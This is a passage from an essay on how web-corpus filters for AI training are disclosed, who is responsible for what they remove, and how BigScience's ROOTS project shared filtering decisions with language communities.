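Outsiders also can't check the reasons a company publishes. A company that chose a filter because it was cheap can say it chose the filter for safety. But anyone with the raw pages and the filter can recalculate a removal rate. Readers can also use that rate to judge a threshold without knowing why the engineers chose it. For example, if a filter removes 40% of a dialect's good pages to catch a little more spam, readers can decide whether that trade is acceptable.

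For public disclosure, the share of data removed and the groups checked seem more valuable than the reason for the choice. Inside a company, the reason is probably more valuable, because a colleague who wants to change a setting can measure its effects but may have no way to learn that someone chose it for a benchmark the team no longer uses.

### Trade secrets and cost

Developers' concern about secrecy has some basis. In 2024, an industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that expertise and judgement in selecting data are part of what sets AI companies apart. Critics of data filtering would agree that selection takes judgement, but the two sides disagree about whether this is a reason to publish the choices or keep them secret.

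How much a company loses by disclosing a pipeline choice depends on the choice. It loses little by naming Shutterstock's blocklist, which has been public since 2012, or the standard rules on word counts and repeated lines, which anyone can download. It could lose more by disclosing an unusual data source or a classifier that took months to build. A rival could learn a lot from the examples used to train the classifier, but much less from the fact that it removed 12% of one group's pages and 20% of another's. Companies could therefore publish a filter's effects without revealing how they built it. They may still resist, because a bad figure can lead to criticism and perhaps a lawsuit, but trade-secret law isn't meant to protect companies from embarrassment.

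Some secrecy is also useful, because a search company or spammer that knows exactly which words and thresholds a pipeline uses can write pages that pass its filters. That is an argument for delaying or withholding the exact settings, but not the removal rates.

Another California law, SB 53, offers a possible compromise. According to Sokhansanj, it lets AI developers redact trade secrets from the documents they publish, and the state leaves such secrets out of its own public reports. Under a similar rule for filters, a regulator could see the complete entry and the public a shorter one. Sokhansanj warns that such provisions can undercut transparency, because companies decide what to redact and may redact too much.

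The cost of disclosure falls unevenly. *AI Model Facts*, by a16z, a venture capital firm with a financial interest in AI start-ups, argues that penalties for inaccurate disclosures make compliance very expensive for small companies, while large ones already have the lawyers. AB 2013 has no exemption for small developers. It also applies to anyone who substantially modifies an existing model, including by fine-tuning it, and the courts haven't settled what they must disclose about the original model.

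Most of the expense that a16z describes comes from checking that a disclosure contains no errors, not from writing it. An engineer who has just compared three thresholds needs only a few minutes to note which one they chose and what it removed. Reconstructing old decisions is much harder. The Assembly committee acknowledged that developers of existing systems might have no record of when they first and last used a dataset, and the final law requires only the first date.

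Lawmakers could lower the legal risk by specifying a fixed set of fields to complete for each filter. A small company would then know when it had finished, and a court would have less reason to question the limits of the state's power. The present wording leaves what *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) calls a specification gap, where the required disclosures don't match the policy's goals.

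That paper also describes a gap in enforcement, using evidence from nutrition labels. Claims about filters would be harder to check than food labels, because an inspector can buy a packet of biscuits and measure the sugar, but nobody outside a company can recalculate the removal rates for a closed corpus. A false figure could stand for years unless a regulator or an independent auditor had access to the raw pages.

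## Assigning responsibility and sharing the decision

A record of what a filter removed does little for the people whose pages it removed unless someone has to answer for the decision. In a large organisation, it can be hard to say who that is. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson named this the problem of many hands and argued that when many officials contribute to a decision in many ways, it becomes difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible.

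In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to software. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, extends her argument to machine learning. No single person in a company makes all the development decisions. Different groups write different parts, often reusing outsiders' code, and the finished program depends on other programs and on hardware. A web corpus fits this description well, since its engineers may run one project's language identifier and another company's word list over pages that Common Crawl collected.

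Nissenbaum also noticed that developers excuse failures as bugs, which everyone expects software to have. A data engineer can similarly call a wrongly removed page a statistical error. Cooper and colleagues reply that the standard for calling an error unavoidable changes as tools and norms improve. In 2019 a team could perhaps have said that nobody knew how many harmless pages a word list would remove. That excuse has been weak since 2021, when Dodge and colleagues published their audit of C4.

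### Who could have saved the clinic's page

Suppose C4's word list removed a clinic's page on contraception, another team later trained a model on C4, and a company put that model into a health app that gives vague answers about contraception. The other team and the company are invented. So is the manager who supervised the C4 team's choice of filter, since nobody has published who that was.

| Who | What they knew or could have found out | What they could have changed |
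|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock's staff | The list was subjective and meant for search suggestions | They could have warned against other uses |
| The engineer | One listed word removes a whole page | The rule, after reading some removed pages |
| The manager | Nobody on the team had the job of looking after the data | Staffing, the deadline and the choice of tests |
| The lawyer | What the company could safely publish | The terms of release, and perhaps a demand for a review |
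| The later team | After 2021, what the published audit had found | It could have used the version of C4 without the word list |
| The company with the app | What its users ask about | The choice of model, its testing and its post-training |

Each party involved can say someone else is responsible. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), a study of AI supply chains, calls the result a "nobody's fault" environment and attributes it partly to poor record-keeping.

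Thompson returned to the problem in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), arguing that ordinary tests of responsibility work better in organisations than people assume. People are responsible for an outcome if something they did or failed to do helped cause it and they did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Most of the excuses in the clinic's case fail under these tests.

The engineer might say that someone else would have used the same list. Thompson answers that this excuse would apply equally to everyone who could have taken the engineer's place, leaving nobody responsible. Ignorance doesn't excuse the engineer either if it comes from negligence. The engineer didn't have to foresee the loss of this particular page, only that mistakes of this kind were likely. A C4 creator has since called the filter crude. Likewise, a manager who sets a tight deadline should expect shortcuts.

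People who say they had no choice usually mean they disliked their options. Google's lawyers stopped the team from publishing C4, but the team could still have read fifty of the removed pages.

Thompson also recommends describing the outcome precisely, which matters here because the word list may not have caused the app's vague answers. Nobody has tested whether removing such pages changes what a model says about contraception, so it would be unfair to blame the engineer for the answers. But the engineer and the manager can both answer for the narrower failure that a one-word rule removed health pages and nobody checked.

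Philosophers disagree about whether any responsibility is left over once each person has taken their share. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, consider it "too quick" to conclude that individual responsibility falls short in such cases. Thompson thinks an organisation can do more harm than its members can reasonably answer for. C4 gives his view some support, because a small lapse by a few people, who reused a public list without checking it, removed 30 million pages.

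### Who should answer

Engineers are the obvious candidates for this responsibility because they understand the filter and can change it in an afternoon, but they may not feel responsible for its later effects. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Widder and Nafus found in interviews that engineers tend to take responsibility only for the components they control. Holding engineers responsible for what a filter removes would give them a reason to look at the removed data.

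However, blaming engineers can shield the people who set their goals. Punishing whoever added C4's word list would have left the team with the same benchmarks and nobody in charge of the data, and the next engineer would probably have used the same list. Thompson adds that penalties deter carelessness only if they fall on people who could have prevented the outcome.

The company sets the goals and the budget, and it has the money to compensate people and rebuild a pipeline. Courts can fine it without first deciding whether an organisation can be a moral agent. But holding only the company responsible makes everyone inside it equally guilty or equally excused. Thompson cites the official commission on the attacks of September 11, 2001, which chose not to assign individual blame, and he considers such an inquiry an inadequate guide for later decision-makers. A company that apologises for "our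 filtering" similarly gives its engineers little guidance.

Dataset creators often hand responsibility to later users, who know things that the creators can't. For example, only the company that runs a health app knows that its users ask about contraception. But a member of the Common Crawl team told Orr and Crawford that there was "no practical way" to enforce its terms of use, and the researchers point out that a dataset shapes any model that users build from it. Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) observe in *Bringing the People Back In* that people tend to treat an established dataset as neutral and forget the decisions behind it, so users may not see that there was a choice to question.

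*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) would keep the regulated user of a system mainly responsible, but give developers a share based on their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. It notes that suppliers may not know of a risk or may keep what they know confidential, and that a risk may arise only when components from different suppliers are combined. On this view, the later team should answer for ignoring a published audit, but not for a filter that its supplier never disclosed.

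The remaining candidate is a named dataset owner, whose job is to know what each filter removes and to approve changes. Thompson's solution is similar. He would name overseers in advance, so that if a known defect goes uncorrected, everyone knows who should have corrected it. He wants them to be independent and knowledgeable, but admits that these qualities conflict, because people learn how an organisation really works by being close to it.

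A pipeline's named owner would need the power to delay a release, because an owner without authority would just be someone to blame. Thompson warns against just adding oversight to the duties of existing staff. If the owner has that power, responsibility could sensibly be divided so that the company answers to the public, the owner answers to the company for the filters, and later users answer for testing the model in their own products. Engineers would still have to report honestly what they tested and what they skipped.

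### What sign-off and review would add

Researchers have proposed procedures an owner could use. In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a method for companies to audit their own AI systems before release. The auditors define the scope, map the people involved, collect documents, test the system and weigh the risks. In 2021, Ben Hutchinson and colleagues proposed managing datasets as carefully as software, with separate documents for requirements, design, implementation, testing and maintenance.

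For a web pipeline, this could mean that two people must approve each filter before it runs on the full corpus. The engineer would submit a record of the filter like the one described earlier. A reviewer who isn't evaluated on benchmark scores would read a random sample of the pages the filter removes. The owner would then approve the filter for a stated purpose, and using it for any other purpose would require a new review.

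This procedure would have made C4's word list easy to question. Going by the audit by Dodge and colleagues, about 34 of fifty randomly chosen pages that the list removed would have come from groups that weren't largely sexual, such as medicine and law. Reading all fifty at a minute each would have taken less than an hour.

Approval can also become a formality, especially if a pipeline has hundreds of settings. Nobody could carefully review each of *FineWeb2*'s language thresholds, for example, but an owner could approve the formula behind them and then have people look at the languages that lose the most text.

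Internal review still leaves out the clinic, which does not know that a filter removed its page. Cooper and colleagues draw on the political scientist Mark Bovens, who holds that accountability requires a forum of people who can demand an explanation, judge it and perhaps impose a penalty. A builder could create a modest forum by letting site owners look up their web addresses, see which filter removed a page, and ask for a review before the next version of the corpus. Denton and colleagues argue that transparency achieves little without some such way to change the result.

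### How BigScience shared the decision

The largest attempt to involve more people in building a training corpus was BigScience, a research collaboration that began in 2021 with a grant of time on a French public supercomputer. It produced ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte corpus in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages, and used it to train the model BLOOM. More than 1,200 people registered, and most of the work took place in 30 working groups, including ones for finding data, preparing it and governing its use.

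*BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) describes a decision process based on consensus. Before a decision went ahead, the group had to address the concerns of participants who were directly affected by it or had relevant expertise. Participants also wrote an ethical charter and adopted the final version through a questionnaire, so that people who couldn't attend the discussions could take part.

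The project started with eight of the world's most widely spoken languages and added related ones on the advice of language communities. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) reports that any three people fluent in another language could then add it if they agreed to choose its sources and guide its processing. Groups such as Masakhane, a network of African language researchers, helped run public events where people proposed and described sources. The organisers wanted text from the regions and dialects of each language. They documented potential sources before collecting any text, according to *Documenting Geographically and Contextually Diverse Data Sources* (2022). The effort identified 252 sources, and participants suggested another 456 websites.

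People chose the sources for 62% of the finished corpus. The other 38% came from OSCAR, the web corpus discussed earlier. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) describes how native speakers of 13 languages set the filters for OSCAR, using a visual tool that showed which documents each threshold would remove. They also edited the word lists for their languages, under written instructions to keep only words that are always sexual and associated with pornography, and to remove insults, words for race or sexual orientation, and any word with a medical, scientific or everyday use.

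| | C4 | Web portion of ROOTS |
|---|---|---|
| Who settled the list | Shutterstock's staff, for a search box | Native speakers, starting from existing lists |
| Words with medical uses | Stay on the list | Come off the list |
| What removes a page | One listed word | Too high a share of listed words |
| Pages removed | 7.6% | About 1% in each language |

The removal rates aren't strictly comparable because the two filters ran on different crawls. Still, the clinic's page would probably have survived the ROOTS word list, since "sex" has obvious medical uses. The team wanted its automatic filters to catch only text that people hadn't written for other people, such as spam. It left judgements about content to the people choosing sources, whom it considered more accountable than a filter.

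The team also caught mistakes by looking at examples. For one website, an early version of the pipeline kept only 7 megabytes of text. The site had moved its articles to new addresses between crawls, so a rule meant to delete repeated menus was deleting the articles too. After the team corrected this, the pipeline kept 134 megabytes.

### What went wrong with ROOTS

Akiki and colleagues say the group should ideally have decided how to govern data before looking for sources, and chosen sources before preparing the text. But the computing grant had a deadline, so many of these steps ran in parallel, with mixed results. The team had developed a tool for finding personal information in more than 100 languages, but couldn't assess its effects in time, so it used simpler pattern matching on the web text. A bug also removed all GitHub code that wasn't under the GPL, a type of open-source licence.

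The biggest disappointment was how little text the project found in African languages. The Niger-Congo family, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Zulu, supplied about 0.4 gigabytes, or 0.025% of the corpus. English supplied more than a thousand times as much. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, had 170 kilobytes, about the length of a short book. Speakers could keep bad filters from removing the text they had, but they couldn't find much more. Laurençon and colleagues acknowledge that relying on medium and large digital collections still favours privileged voices.

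The team also had trouble getting permission to use the text. It asked some providers directly, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, and kept sources separate for most of the process so that it could follow each one's terms. When Le Scao and colleagues described the result, they could distribute only 223 of the 498 parts. For the crawled text, it was nearly impossible to find individual writers and ask for their consent.

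BigScience had also planned a permanent international body to look after language data. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) describes its design. Data providers would sign agreements with the institutions hosting their data, specifying what others could do with it. The project had not fully established the body when training began.

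BigScience shows that speakers can set filters for a large corpus, but it provides no evidence that this gives a model different values.

### Control by a language community

BigScience invited communities into a project that others had started, whereas Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, runs its own. It built speech recognition for the Māori language from recordings that speakers contributed. It holds the recordings under a licence based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, and permits uses that benefit Māori. The community can therefore refuse a particular use after the data has been collected, which speakers in BigScience mostly could not. But these speakers knowingly gave their recordings to an organisation they could identify, and the people who wrote most web pages have no such relationship with those who collect them.

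Some recent projects give speakers a smaller role than choosing sources or deciding how much text a filter may remove. For *FineWeb2* in 2025 and *CommonLID* in 2026, native speakers labelled text for tests that others had designed.

### Whether sharing works at web scale

Choosing sources by hand doesn't produce enough text for a very large model. BigScience had over a thousand participants and still lacked about a third of the data it wanted for its computing budget, which is one reason it turned to OSCAR. ROOTS was also small compared with current datasets such as FineWeb, which holds 15 trillion tokens in English alone.

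Setting filters is cheaper because the work grows with the number of languages, not the number of pages. Suppose that for each of *FineWeb2*'s 1,868 language-script pairs, three speakers each review 100 pages at a minute per page. That would take about 9,300 hours and, at $25 an hour, cost around $234,000, a little more than six of the training runs in *Alignment Pretraining*. Finding three qualified readers for every language would be harder than paying them. A builder could begin with the languages the model is meant to serve and use an automatic rule for the rest.

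### Who speaks for a group

Three fluent people can identify pages in their language but can't represent everyone who uses it. Jernite and colleagues concede that BigScience's participants represented only a small portion of the world's languages and cultures. They also warn that whoever writes the rules first tends to protect their own interests.

The ROOTS filters show why responsibility is hard to assign. Native speakers set the thresholds, and the filters then removed 5.2% of the Basque documents, 17.2% of the English and 48.8% of the Bengali. The Bengali crawl may have contained far more spam, or the people who set its thresholds may have been stricter. Having a second group of Bengali speakers set thresholds independently would have helped to show which.

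A small panel can also answer some questions better than others. The audit of African American Language showed that a few speakers can judge whether a page is real writing in their dialect, but they may not agree on which portrayals of a community are harmful.

Consultation can also add to the problem of many hands. Cooper and colleagues point out that when users help design a system, its developer can later blame them for the harm it causes. A company could say that Bengali speakers had approved a bad filter, even if they were unpaid and had only an afternoon to decide. The record should state what the speakers advised, what the company did with the advice, and who in the company made the final decision.

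### Writers who want to be left out

An audit of removal rates counts every removed page as a loss, but some writers would be glad to have their pages removed. A support group may have written for its own members, and an author may object to a company profiting from their work. BigScience participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia warned that fully open data could be used to exploit communities. Jernite and colleagues therefore propose principles that include a right for individuals and communities to control whether public resources include their language data, and a right to share in the benefits.

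This doesn't excuse a careless filter. C4's word list removed the clinic's page without anyone asking the clinic, which may have wanted as many readers as possible. It also kept the pages of many people who might have objected. Builders who want to respect refusals need a separate process for them, and audits should count pages excluded at their owners' request separately from pages removed by filters.

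Refusals can conflict with other people's interests. ROOTS has only 3.6 megabytes of Wolof, so if one large publisher withdrew, a model might work noticeably worse for Wolof speakers who want to use it. The publisher still has a right to refuse, and the other speakers' need is a reason to offer the publisher better terms, such as payment or a say in how developers use the text.

Communities' refusals to have their text included work best before a corpus is released. Orr and Crawford note that copies of datasets keep circulating on other sites after their creators withdraw them. Builders who plan to publish a corpus should therefore first ask the communities they can identify whether to include their text, and leave out the text of those that say no.
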